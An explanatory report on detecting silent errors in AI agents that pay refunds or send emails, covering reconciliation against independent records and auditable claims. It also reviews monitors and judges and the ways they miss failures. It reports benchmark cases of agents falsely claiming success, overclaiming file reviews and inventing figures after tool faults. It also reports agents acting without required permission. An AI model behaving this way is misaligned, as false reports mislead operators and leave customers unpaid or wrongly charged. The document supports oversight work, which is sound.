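# Detecting silent errors in AI systems that take consequential actions

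## What a silent error is and why the system does not reveal it

A silent error is a wrong or missing action that raises no alarm because the system handles and reports it as normal. Any automated system can make one, and many of the best-documented efforts to find them come from conventional software, finance and public benefits. The problem now extends to AI agents, which are language models set up to act through other software, for instance by paying a refund or sending an email.

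A consequential action changes something outside the system, such as a payment, a refusal, an order or a message. A person who reads a chatbot's poor answer has some chance of noticing the problem. But if an agent marks a refund as paid when no money has moved, the customer is still owed the money and the company's books are wrong, and it may be weeks before the customer or the company finds out.

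The operator is the organisation that runs the system and is responsible for its actions. The vendor is the company that supplies the system, and often the logs and dashboards the operator uses to monitor it. The harness is the software that runs the language model as an agent. It passes the model's tool calls (structured requests such as "refund order 5518, 40 dollars") to other programs, and it usually writes the log as well.

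*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives two typical cases from customer service. In one, an airline agent tells a customer that it has updated the reservation and refunded $686 to the customer's card, but the database has no record of the refund. In the other, a retail agent confirms a return request that does not exist. Advani calls this false success, which means that the system claims to have completed an action when the state of the world shows that it did not. In simulated airline and retail service, nearly half of the failed runs ended this way. A crash or an open refusal would have made the failure visible, but in these cases the customer leaves satisfied and the request remains unfulfilled.

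### Why the reports stay clean

For example, a customer asks a retailer for a refund. The harness gives the model the customer's message, the retailer's refund rules and a list of available tools. The model replies with a tool call, which the harness forwards to the payment processor. When the processor responds, the harness logs the exchange and returns the response to the model. The model then writes a closing message to the customer and sets the request's status to "paid", and the dashboard counts these statuses.

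This chain can fail at several points while the status still shows "paid" and no one is alerted. The model may write the closing message without having made the call. The processor may acknowledge the instruction, but the bank may reject the transfer two days later, when no program is waiting for an answer. Or the processor may make the payment but respond so slowly that the harness treats the call as failed and sends it again, paying the customer twice.

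Standard software monitoring tracks whether systems run and respond, not whether their actions are correct. Uptime is the share of time a service responds, and an error count rises when a program crashes or another system returns a failure code. The double payment does add one timeout to that count, but engineers expect some timeouts, and this one ended in a successful retry. A refund to the wrong person affects neither measure, because the processor carried out the harness's request exactly.

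Even the status an agent reports can be almost useless for detecting errors. AppWorld is a test environment in which agents carry out tasks in simulated shopping, payment and email apps, and finish by writing "success" or "fail" to a database. Advani examined published runs from four agent designs and found that two wrote "success" every time they finished, whether or not they had done the task correctly, so a dashboard built on that field would have shown no failures for either.

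A more detailed log is of limited help, because the harness writes that too. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents in a sandbox that independently logged the traffic between harness and model, then compared this log with the record each harness had saved. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call per turn. When the model sent three in one reply, the harness rejected the reply, asked for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor its own rejection. SWE-agent rejected replies, for this or one other reason, in 19 of its 28 runs with one of the models. The resulting records contained no false lines, and each one seemed complete and orderly.

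Of the 365 unaltered records, the comparison found 33 that would mislead a reader. Nearly all of them came from SWE-agent, so one product is mostly at fault. But nothing in a given record showed whether it was one of the 33, and only the ledger revealed the gaps. These were short programming tasks, not payments, but the arrangement carries over, with one piece of software both acting and writing the only account of the action.

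That arrangement seems to be normal. Dai and colleagues also searched the source code of sixteen agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. They found none. Thirteen frameworks kept nothing of the kind, and the other three kept a log that the running system itself wrote. The count calls for a little caution because language models read the code and the human spot-check did not include this property, though models from two vendors agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts.

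Automatic tests can also miss an error because they check only part of what the operator cares about. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) covers 1,030 recorded runs of seven agent frameworks on programming tasks and identifies 170 confirmed silent failures, in which code passes its unit tests (small automatic checks of single functions) but omits a security requirement. The tasks all came from security-focused collections, so the proportion is weak evidence of how often such failures occur in ordinary work.

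Whether a mistake is silent sometimes depends on the form of the instruction. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into successes, clean failures and silent failures. In a clean failure, the action does not take effect and the agent receives an error it can respond to. In a silent failure, the action takes effect on the wrong target without any signal. For example, if an agent tries to replace lines 40 to 52 in a file that has since shifted by one line, it overwrites the wrong lines and reports success.

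Althoubi tested 640 edits to 224 files. After a one-line shift, edits that gave line numbers corrupted 99.1 percent of the files. Under strict matching, edits that quoted the text to be replaced never caused silent errors, because the edit failed and the agent got an error if the quotation did not match. Payments presumably work similarly. A refund instruction with only an order number will go through if the number is valid, even if it belongs to the wrong order. If the instruction also includes the customer's name and the amount, the processor can reject the refund when those details don't match the order.

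### What the operator can compare the reports with

To find a silent error, the operator needs information that the system did not produce. An independent record is a record of the action written by a second writer, meaning a party or component that the checked system does not control. For a refund, it could be the bank's statement, and for an email, the log of the gateway that delivered it. A copy of the agent's log in another database does not qualify. A payment report that reaches the retailer through the agent vendor's dashboard needs further checking before it can qualify.

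In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) defines a checkable claim partly by who writes the records used to check it. An operator who says that a person approves every external email has to name the policy, the emails and period covered, the records that would show whether the claim is true, and who writes each record. Researchers who test agents have also started to consider who produces the evidence. The test procedure in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) uses logs of tool calls and snapshots of the environment before and after a run, collected through channels that the agents cannot manipulate, and gives no weight to the agents' self-reports.

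Reconciliation means comparing two records of the same actions item by item, in both directions. Each refund in the agent's report should appear in the bank's records, and each payment in the bank's records should appear in the report. Accountants have long used this method, and it doesn't depend on how the system reached its decisions.

Detecting other errors requires a person to judge the case again, which takes time. The operator therefore samples some of the system's decisions at random and has someone decide those cases again from the original evidence.

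An audit trail is a record that lets a person later reconstruct an action and the grounds for it. Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events, from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. As Zhao points out, the article does not specify which records would settle a given claim. An operator could comply and still have no evidence of what happened except the harness's own log. Sealing the log cryptographically would not change that, because a seal shows only that nobody has altered an entry since the harness wrote it, and the entry could have been false from the start.

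### Four kinds of error

The kind of error the operator is looking for matters because a check that works well on one kind can be useless on another.

A system can report an action it did not take. The 686-dollar refund is an example, as is every false success. In auditing terms, these reports fail on occurrence. Zhao takes the term from ISA 315, an international auditing standard that distinguishes occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (the record contains every event).

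An agent can also take an action and not report it, which is a failure of completeness. For example, it might send a refund a second time after a timeout but report only one refund. Even a careful reading of the report won't reveal the second payment, because the report has no entry for it, so the search has to start from the bank's records.

An agent can also carry out an action with the wrong details, such as refunding 400 dollars instead of 40, or sending a refund to a card that the customer cancelled last year. If the agent's report shows 40 dollars and the bank's record shows 400, comparing the two exposes the error. But if the agent misread the order, instructed the bank to pay 400 and reported 400, the records agree, and the operator needs another source, in this case the original order, to detect the error.

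Finally, the system can make a wrong decision and carry it out correctly. Suppose an agent refuses a refund that the retailer's rules allow, tells the customer it has refused, and logs the refusal. Every record of this case is accurate. Technical checks on execution also miss the error. The verifier that Althoubi proposes checks, before an action takes effect, whether the action as written is valid and unambiguous, but by design it does not judge whether the intended change was right. Only someone who applies the rules to the evidence again can find the mistake, and only if the rules are definite enough for an agent to break.

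### A refund agent

In this hypothetical example, a retailer uses an AI agent to handle refund requests. In one month the agent decides 40,000 requests and reports that it paid 30,000 and refused 10,000. The service stays up all month, and the dashboard shows no errors.

The retailer does not know that 120 of the refunds the agent reported as paid never reached the customer. Another 60 customers received their refund twice, though the report shows one payment for each. The agent also refused 300 requests that the retailer's policy allowed and granted 100 that it excluded. If no request had more than one of these errors, they affected 580 cases, or 1.45 percent of the month's decisions.

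| What went wrong | Cases | Kind of error | Agent's report | Check that can find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund never paid | 120 | Reported but not done | Paid | Reconciliation with the bank's records |
| Refund paid twice | 60 | Done but not reported (the second payment) | Paid once | Reconciliation, starting from the bank's records |
| Request wrongly refused | 300 | Wrong decision carried out correctly | Refused | Re-examination of sampled refusals |
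| Request wrongly granted | 100 | Wrong decision carried out correctly | Paid | Re-examination of sampled payments |

The example contains no payments with wrong details, which keeps the figures easy to follow.

A computer can do most of the matching in a reconciliation, so the retailer can check all 30,000 reported refunds and every payment the bank made. Even a perfect match would not reveal any of the 400 wrong decisions. The 300 wrongful refusals, the largest group, do not appear in the bank's records, because no money moves when a refund is refused.

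Re-examination has the opposite weakness. A reviewer who opens one of the 120 unpaid cases finds a valid request and a correct decision to pay it, and will pass the case unless someone also checks whether the payment was made. The retailer can re-examine only a sample of decisions, so it will learn roughly how many are wrong but will correct only the wrong ones in the sample.

Both checks use the audit trail. Reconciliation needs an identifier for each refund that also appears in the bank's data. A reviewer needs the customer's original message, the order, and the policy in force that day. If the trail holds only the agent's summary of the message, a reviewer who relies on it will tend to repeat any misreading by the agent.

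Customers will report only some of the agent's errors. A customer who asks about a missing refund may well be talking to the same agent, which looks up the request and finds the status "paid". Customers who received a refund twice, or one they were not entitled to, have little reason to report it. Customers complain about both wrongful and correct refusals, and the retailer cannot tell which are which without deciding the cases again.

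## How often AI agents report success when the action failed

The figure of 120 unpaid refunds in the retailer's month is invented. Most real measurements come from benchmarks, which are sets of test tasks, usually in a simulated environment, where researchers can compare an agent's claims with what happened. Published rates range from under 1 percent to over 50 percent, partly because the tasks differ and researchers divide by different totals.

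### Customer service and personal apps

Advani took 9,876 recorded runs from the public leaderboard of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays the customer and the agent changes records in a simulated company's systems. The agents ran on eight models: GPT-5.2, GLM-5, two Qwen models, the Flash and Pro versions of Gemini 3, and the Sonnet and Opus versions of Claude 4.5. After each run, a program compares the systems' final state with the state the task required, and the two did not match in 1,730 runs.

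Some of these agents had said that they could not help. To separate them from the others, Advani searched each closing message for fixed phrases. "Has been" or "successfully" counted as a completion claim, and "I cannot" or an offer to transfer the customer counted as an admission. Advani classed the messages with only a claim as false successes (616), those with only an admission as honest failures (753), and the rest as ambiguous (361). The method is crude, but a person who labelled 200 of the clear cases before seeing the program's labels agreed with 91.5 percent of them.

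| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False successes as a share of failed runs | False successes as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 9.8% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 10.4% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 6.2% |

The last column, calculated from the others, shows false successes as a share of all runs. In retail, 22.2 percent of runs failed (895 of 4,029), and the agent reported success in 47 percent of those failures, so 10.4 percent of all runs were false successes. Operators need this figure to estimate how many silent errors to expect, but papers tend to emphasize the share of failures. If every ambiguous case were also a false success, the overall rate would rise from 6.2 to 9.9 percent.

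An operator who sees only the agent's reports may prefer a third figure, the share of completion claims that are false. If all 8,146 successful runs ended with a completion claim, 616 of 8,762 claims, or 7 percent, were false.

For the simulated apps of AppWorld, Advani used the status each agent had written, so he did not need to interpret any wording. He left out the two agent designs that always wrote "success". The other two produced 1,879 failed runs with a status, and 75.8 percent of those said "success". Across all 3,510 runs in which these two designs wrote a status, they wrote "success" 2,014 times, and 1,425 of those were false. So about 41 percent of these runs were false successes, and a "success" entry was wrong 71 percent of the time. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeekCoder, which are all old by now and failed far more often than the tau2-bench models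 did.

Models also differ in the share of their failures that are false successes. On tau2-bench, the share was 13 percent for GPT-5.2 and 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, which writes out its reasoning before acting. Advani found that this reasoning tended to contain arguments that an action should have worked, but no check of whether it had.

### When tools fail or give uncertain answers

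*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested agents on 30 tasks involving files, databases and a local web server, with one tool call in each run set to fail in one of nine ways. The agents used Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Across 2,100 runs, they reached the correct answer 45.6 percent of the time, reported a problem or gave no result 37.1 percent of the time, and stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact 17.3 percent of the time.

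The kind of fault mattered more than the model. When a tool denied permission, agents invented an answer in 15.3 percent of runs and mostly admitted failure. When a tool returned part of the data and no error, they invented an answer in 38.3 percent. In one such run, an agent reported total revenue of 32,000 dollars, the sum of the half of the rows it had received. The true total was 48,750 dollars. In a further experiment, Kaynar and colleagues kept the failing call the same and varied only the tool's reply. Agents invented answers in 35.2 percent of runs when the reply was misleading partial data and in 16 percent when it was a plain refusal. A refund agent would presumably face this problem when an order system returns the first page of a customer's orders without indicating that there are more.

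These results also show that a model whose failures are more often silent can still make fewer silent errors overall, because it fails less often. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed in 37.1 percent of its runs, and about half of those failures were invented answers, while Llama 3.1 8B failed in 81.1 percent, and about a third were invented. Haiku therefore gave invented answers in 19 percent of all its runs, compared with 25.9 percent for Llama.

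Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor that combined a stronger model with programmed checks that the agent's figures appeared in, or followed from, the tool results. Invented answers fell from 17.3 to 10.8 percent of runs. When the agent received only partial data, they fell only from 38.3 to 32.1 percent, because a total computed from half the rows agrees with the rows the agent received. Telling the agent never to invent data reduced the overall rate to 13.7 percent but did not help with partial data.

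A tool can also complete an action without confirming it, which is how the retailer's agent pays a customer twice. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) simulated this failure with an agent running on Gemini Flash-Lite. The agent had to either activate a customer account and send exactly one welcome message, or record an invoice. It ran 300 times, 25 for each combination of task, fault level and retry method.

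At the highest fault level, tool calls had a 35 percent chance of timing out after sending the request. Agents that retried without checking whether the action had taken effect duplicated it in 72 percent of the customer runs and 76 percent of the invoice runs. With verify-before-retry, the harness looked this up first and attached an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the receiving system ignore a repeated request. Duplicates fell to 20 percent of runs in both tasks. The remaining ones probably occurred because a lookup can return old data when an update takes time to appear.

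The 72 and 76 percent come from agents whose prompt told them to retry without checking and to leave out the keys, so they are not estimates of ordinary behaviour. The study also covers only one small model and two tasks. In the invoice task, 96 percent of the simple-retry runs at the highest fault level ended in the required state despite the duplicates, so a benchmark that scores only the final state would have counted nearly all of these runs as successes.

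Althoubi's 99.1 percent corruption rate applies to edits by line number after a file has shifted, and he created the shifts himself. He tested his checks on only 42 commands and 9 edits written by a real model. All were valid, but the sample is too small to estimate how often models make such mistakes. Even without a shift, edits that identified their target by function name changed a different function with the same name 12.7 percent of the time.

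Althoubi also measured the drawbacks of preventing these errors. His guard for edits rejects any ambiguous match and let through one silent error in 8,320 trials. On shifted or re-indented files, though, it completed only about half the edits, while a more permissive method completed 98 percent and put about 2 percent in the wrong place. A similar check on shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer, caught 95.8 percent of invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10 percent of valid ones.

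### Making the agent look at the result

In the telecom part of tau2-bench, only 3 percent of failures were false successes, and 79 percent were honest failures. The simulated customer there can check the state of the system independently, whereas in the airline and retail parts only the agent can. This difference may explain the low rate of false successes, but Advani treats that as a hypothesis because the benchmark has just one such domain, with 15 false successes, and telecom tasks differ from the others in other ways too.

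Better evidence that checking helps comes from computer-aided design (CAD), where software can measure the finished part exactly. In *Done Is Not Correct*, Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.7-Max write code for 13 mechanical parts. Each model tried each part three times, for 156 attempts per condition.

When the models had a single try and no measurements, they reported that the part was finished in 153 of 156 attempts, and 55 of those reports were wrong. In 33 of the 55, the code produced no valid part, which is easy to notice. The other 22, or 14.1 percent of all attempts, were silent failures, in which the part looked fine but had an error such as a missing recess or a misplaced hole.

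In another condition, the harness measured each version of the part and accepted a claim of success only after the agent had seen the measurements of its final version. Silent failures fell to 5 of 156, or 3.2 percent, and the share of claims that were correct rose from 64 to 96 percent. To test whether the measurements alone explained this, Rodrigues and colleagues ran the agents again with the same measurements but let them declare a part done before seeing the final ones. There were 14 silent failures, an increase that could be due to chance (p = 0.056), but only 68 percent of claims were correct, so the rule about when an agent may claim success clearly mattered.

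The main comparison, which also included a third agent design, had 31 silent failures. Thirteen of them came from one bracket whose specification could be read in two ways. Without that bracket, the rates were 11.1 percent for the single try and 1.4 percent with enforced measurement.

An agent can see evidence that it failed and still report success. DeepSeek-V3.2 made a bushing, a kind of sleeve, with a hole 15 millimetres deep instead of the required 30. The measurements showed this. In its last message, the agent mentioned the problem and then declared the part done.

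*RUIBench* (2026) tests coding agents on controlling robots. Claude Code claimed to have completed the task in 82.1 percent of its failed episodes, and Codex did so in 70.9 percent. Yet a fresh model shown only the final images that the agent had already received recognised 70.2 percent of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9 percent of Codex's.

### Asking a model to find the false successes

A common way to monitor agents is to have another language model, called a judge, read the record of each run and decide whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini as judges on 295 tau2-bench runs. He tried five kinds of prompt with each model and also gave three of the judges the full task specification.

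He scored the judges by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The best configuration, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reading the runs without the agent's closing message, scored 0.64. On AppWorld, three of the judges saw only lists of tool calls and had to tell false successes from honest failures. The best score there was 0.54.

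The judges seem to have taken a confident closing message as evidence of success. On tau2-bench, their AUROC fell to between 0.18 and 0.30 when they had to distinguish false successes from failures the agent had admitted, so they usually rated the admitted failure as more suspicious. An operator reviewing the cases such a judge flagged would spend much of the time on failures the agent had already reported.

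Simple text classifiers did better than the judges. They learn from labelled runs which words and word pairs tend to accompany false success. On tasks they had not seen, they reached an AUROC of about 0.83. On AppWorld, a classifier that used the sequence of tool calls reached 0.95. If an operator reviewed the most suspicious 10 percent of tau2-bench runs, the classifier would find 72 percent of the false successes, compared with 13 percent for the best judge. Half of the runs the classifier flagged would be false alarms.

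The classifiers depend heavily on the vocabulary of the business they were trained on. A classifier trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, scored below 0.70. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain raised one version's score to between 0.79 and 0.83, but an operator would first have to find and confirm the false successes among those examples some other way.

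*RECEIPT* (2026) gives a less encouraging result for classifiers. It tests agents on web service operations in which a program may pause and prompt for an answer. The standard agent produced 153 verified successes and 34 false ones across five models, and a classifier that flagged 10 percent of runs found only 6 of the 34. Changing the harness to detect these prompts and report them to the agent cut the false successes to 9.

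A judge model may not be necessary when the agent's answer can be recalculated. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026), a Gemini 2.5 Flash judge detected 54.8 percent of failures and raised false alarms on 5.2 percent of healthy runs. It caught only 18 percent of the cases in which the agent had received corrupted data. In a separate test, a program recalculated the agent's stated total from the tool results and detected 60 percent of failures, with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. Adding a check that the agent had made every required call raised the detection rate to 96 percent. The tasks suited this method because each had a total to recalculate and a known list of required calls.

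Customer satisfaction is no more reliable as a sign that the action succeeded. In a retail case from *GAUGE* (2026), an agent told a simulated customer that it had changed both of their orders, and the customer ended the conversation satisfied. The conversation scored 7 out of 7 on two automated ratings and 5.5 from a human panel, but one of the orders had never changed. In an airline case from the same paper, a GPT-5.4 judge flagged a wrong booking that the customer was happy with. This is only one example, but Advani's judges are older models, and current ones may do better than his figures suggest. Adding a second judge helps less if both make the same mistakes.

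### Newer models

More recent models still make false claims about their work. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review collections of files and used the tool calls to check which files each agent had opened. The models included Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5, three versions of GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6. In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agent read no distinctive line from at least one of the files. In 409 of these runs it claimed a complete review, and in another 213 it did not mention the gap. Together these make up 80.4 percent of the incomplete reviews and 55 percent of all runs.

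Opus 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 36 of its 100 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 34. Agents that made this false claim missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. These are not failed consequential actions, because reading files changes nothing outside the system. They matter because a refund agent might similarly say that it checked a customer's order history before refusing a refund, without having checked it.

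Vendors have begun testing for the problem themselves. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores its Claude 5 models on false claims of task completion in their system cards, the reports a vendor publishes about a model's tests. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviours seen in coding.

*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) tests agents on websites whose behaviour the researchers have altered. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a forged success message, and finished without checking the order's status. Four of the six agents that read pages as text declared the task complete in nearly every run, and 54 to 85 percent of those runs had failed. The other two, Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, declared completion in only about 65 percent of runs. Their declarations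 were hardly more reliable, with 55 and 58 percent wrong, but because they made fewer of them, they falsely reported success in about 36 and 38 percent of all their runs.

Agents' admissions of failure may be more trustworthy than their claims of success. In two parts of *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build or improve other agents, the records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial or complete failure. The numbers are small, but they suggest that operators should concentrate their checks on reported successes.

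### Why these rates do not transfer directly

At the telecom rate from tau2-bench, the retailer's agent would report about 150 false successes a month across 40,000 requests. At the retail rate, it would report about 4,200. The retail figure may be too high, because a tau2-bench run can contain several requests and one mistake fails the whole run. In the *GAUGE* retail case, for example, 12 of the agent's 13 tool calls were correct. Many real refund requests are probably simpler, so the agent would fail less often and report fewer false successes, even if it reported the same share of its failures as successes.

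Rates from experiments with planted faults also need to be multiplied by how often such faults occur in use. Kaynar and colleagues found invented answers in 17.3 percent of runs in which they had set a tool to fail. If 2 percent of the retailer's requests ran into such a fault, the same rate would produce invented answers in about 0.35 percent of all requests, in addition to any errors made when the tools worked. This estimate assumes that the retailer's faults resemble those in the experiment, where the rate varied several-fold with the kind of fault.

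The graders also make mistakes. An engineer re-examined a sample of the CAD parts without seeing the grader's verdicts and passed 3 of the 18 supposed silent failures outside the ambiguous bracket task. The engineer was a co-author but had not written the grader or the specifications.

A benchmark that measures only outcomes can also count a run as a success when the agent made an error that would matter to an operator. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested 14 models on simulated cases in which an agent helps a patient obtain care. Of the 921 runs that reached every required outcome, 254 broke a rule along the way, most often by acting without a necessary permission.

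Data from real use would avoid some of these problems, but its rates also depend on the denominator. Smyth and colleagues cite a study of 20,574 coding-agent sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58 percent of the misaligned episodes. That figure is a share of the problems found, not the chance that a given report is false. The retailer can use the published rates to judge whether a search is worthwhile, but it has to check a random sample of its own cases to learn its own rate.

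## Deciding what to check and which records can settle it

Checking starts with a list of the agent's consequential actions. For each one, the operator writes down what must be true if the action was correct, which record would show that, and who writes the record. The retailer's agent pays refunds, refuses them and sends messages to customers. A payment was correct if the right amount reached the right card once, and the bank's records can largely settle that. They can't settle whether a refusal was correct, because that depends on whether the refund policy excluded the request, and banks don't record refusals.

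The harness configuration is a convenient place to start because it lists the tools the model may call. Zhao separates the configuration, which exists before a run, from the record of the finished run, and only the run record is evidence that an action took place. The configuration can also understate what the agent can do. An agent with a web browser and a saved password can pay someone without any tool called "refund", so the operator should also check what the agent's accounts allow it to do.

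### Turning a statement into a claim that records can settle

Many statements about agents are too loose to check. "Our agent is safe" fails before anyone opens a record, because nobody can tell which records would count for or against it. Zhao calls a claim auditable when it specifies four things in advance:

- the policy that the actions must meet, and its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
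- the records needed to settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each of them
- the decision rule, which fixes what findings would support or contradict the claim

The definition adapts ISAE 3000, an international standard for professionals who examine another party's statement. Before accepting a job, these professionals check whether suitable criteria exist for judging the statement and whether they can obtain the evidence.

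The retailer might start with the claim "our agent handles refunds correctly". An auditable version of one part of that claim would be that every refund the agent reported as paid in March reached the card used for the order exactly once, in the amount allowed by version 7 of the refund policy. The records for checking this are the agent's report, the original orders and the bank's records, each of which has a different writer. Under the decision rule, a single reported refund with no matching payment in a complete bank record contradicts the claim.

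Rewriting a statement this way usually narrows it. In Zhao's main example, a firm says that a person approves every external email. The auditable version covers only emails with attachments and lets a person approve them in batches. A customer who relies on the original statement should read the auditable version before trusting a favourable verdict.

An auditor can find a claim about every action in a period contradicted, supported or undecidable. The claim is contradicted when the records show that at least one of those actions broke the policy. If the violation is a missing item, such as an approval, the record that should contain it must be complete for the relevant time. The claim is supported when the evidence shows that the records captured every action it covers and that each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

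*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) had earlier used the undecidable verdict for single actions. It proves that if a policy depends on a field missing from every relevant log entry, the log cannot settle whether the agent followed the policy, however many events it holds. Suppose the retailer requires a manager's approval for refunds above 200 dollars, but the log format has no field for approvals. The retailer could log every refund for a year and still be unable to tell from that log whether a manager had approved any of the large ones.

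Following a standard may not prevent such gaps. Zhao examined a September 2026 draft on agent identity from the IETF, which develops internet standards. The draft's minimum audit fields include the action requested but not the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient. A log that met this minimum could show that an agent sent an email but not who it was sent to.

### One claim and five states of evidence

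Zhao made up the email example for teaching and did not run an agent. A firm's agent summarises documents and emails them. Under the firm's policy, every email that sends an attachment to an outside address needs a grant, a permission issued by a program called an authorization server. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email, and the grant must name the recipient and the attachment. The claim to check is that every such email in March 2026 met this policy.

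Three parties write the records. The agent keeps its own log, the authorization server logs the grants, and the mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, logs deliveries and computes a fingerprint of each attachment. What the auditor can conclude depends on which of these records survive and whether they agree:

- With only the agent's configuration, the auditor can see that the agent may email any address and that someone has switched on an approval step. The claim is undecidable, because a configuration contains no emails.
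- For one email, all three records agree. The server logged a person's approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway logged delivery to the same recipient four seconds later, with a matching fingerprint. This email met the policy, but the claim still needs the same evidence for every other email.
- Another email went to a press address. The agent's log shows that someone clicked to confirm it in the chat interface, and the gateway shows the delivery, but the server's log contains no grant. If that log is complete, this one email contradicts the claim.
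- A further email has no grant in any surviving record, but the server's log for that hour was lost when the firm moved its storage. The email is undecidable, because a person may have approved it.
- The agent's log carries a valid signature and lists three external emails with attachments, while the gateway shows four from the same account. The fourth is undecidable, because the agent may have sent it outside its normal path, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the account.

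The click in the chat interface does not count as approval because the agent's own software recorded it and it was not tied to a grant. However, the missing grant does not show that the user didn't want the email sent. The verdict covers only whether the agent followed the policy, and even complete records cannot establish what the user intended.

If an auditor treated the lost log as a missing approval, they could accuse the firm of a violation that never happened. Zhao would report the loss separately, as a record-keeping failure. An auditor can also use each undecidable verdict to identify a repair. To settle cases like the fourth email, the gateway could record which program sent each message.

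The method is untested. Zhao proposes to test it by planting known violations in complete records, deleting some fields or whole logs, and counting how often auditors reach the right verdict, including "undecidable" where that is correct.

### Why the agent's own log cannot prove compliance

Zhao also proves that a log written only by the party under audit can never support a claim that every action complied. In the model used for the proof, the audited party is the agent and the team that runs it. This party may leave actions out of its own log but never records an action it did not take. Independent writers, such as the mail gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party cannot alter their records. A rule for reaching verdicts is sound if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one.

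Two different versions of March would produce the same log. In one, the agent sent two emails, both with valid grants. In the other, it also sent a third email without a grant and left it out of the log. A rule that reads only the log must return the same verdict for both versions. "Supported" would be wrong if the agent sent the third email, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it didn't, so a sound rule has to return "undecidable".

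The argument applies to any log. Even if every entry is clean, the agent may have committed another violation that it did not record. Signing the entries does not help, because leaving out an entry does not change the signatures on the others.

The gateway changes the result because it would record the third email. That entry alone shows only that someone sent the email, but it contradicts the claim if a complete log of grants has no grant for that email. One well-documented violation is therefore enough to contradict a claim, while supporting one requires independent records that would have revealed any violation. Even a gateway does not guarantee support, since an agent might bypass it.

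The same reasoning applies to approvals. If only the agent's interface records that a person approved a payment, the log would look the same if nobody had approved it. Similarly, an approval that omits the amount can't show that the person approved the amount paid. Zhao argues that having a person confirm every action individually may encourage people to click through without thinking, whereas an auditor can still check one approval for a clearly defined batch.

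The model assumes that the audited party never records an action it did not take. This fits AI agents poorly, because agents that report false successes regularly record actions they did not take. The main result still holds, because allowing for invented entries only adds to the histories that could have produced a given log. But contradicting a claim becomes harder. A log entry for a 500-dollar refund without approval does not prove that the agent broke the 200-dollar rule, because the agent may never have paid the money. The auditor needs the bank's record to establish that the payment happened, and some way to trace it to the agent.

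The model also assumes that independent writers make no mistakes, but banks and gateways sometimes do. Still, comparing two writers' accounts has worked well in at least one experiment. Dai and colleagues altered copies of agents' records and used their outside ledger to detect 64 of the 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 clean records.

### Occurrence and completeness as tests

Auditors of company accounts have dealt with one-sided records for much longer. According to a student guide from ACCA, a professional body for accountants, their tests for occurrence and completeness use the same documents but run in opposite directions. To test occurrence, the auditor picks sales from the ledger and traces each one to an invoice, a dispatch note and a customer's order. To test completeness, the auditor starts with customers' orders and checks that each resulting sale appears in the ledger.

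The direction matters because a sample drawn from a list cannot contain anything missing from the list. ACCA illustrates this with a register of a company's equipment. An auditor who picks items from the register and finds them on the premises has shown that those items exist, but has learned nothing about machines the register omits. To find those, the auditor would have to pick machines on the factory floor and look each one up in the register.

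For the retailer, the occurrence test can reveal the 120 unpaid refunds, and only the completeness test can reveal the 60 second payments.

ACCA lists two further tests that apply to refunds. Accuracy is whether the amounts and other details are right, and cut-off is whether transactions appear in the correct period. A refund that the agent reports on 31 March may reach the bank on 2 April, so a retailer checking March needs some of April's bank records, or it will count refunds that arrived in April as missing.

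Auditors also rank evidence by where it comes from. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the US standard on evidence for audits of company accounts, evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it. Evidence the auditor obtains directly is also more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly. If the company passes on electronic information from an outside source, the auditor must find out how the company received and processed it. The auditor must also test whether the company changed it, or test the controls that should prevent changes.

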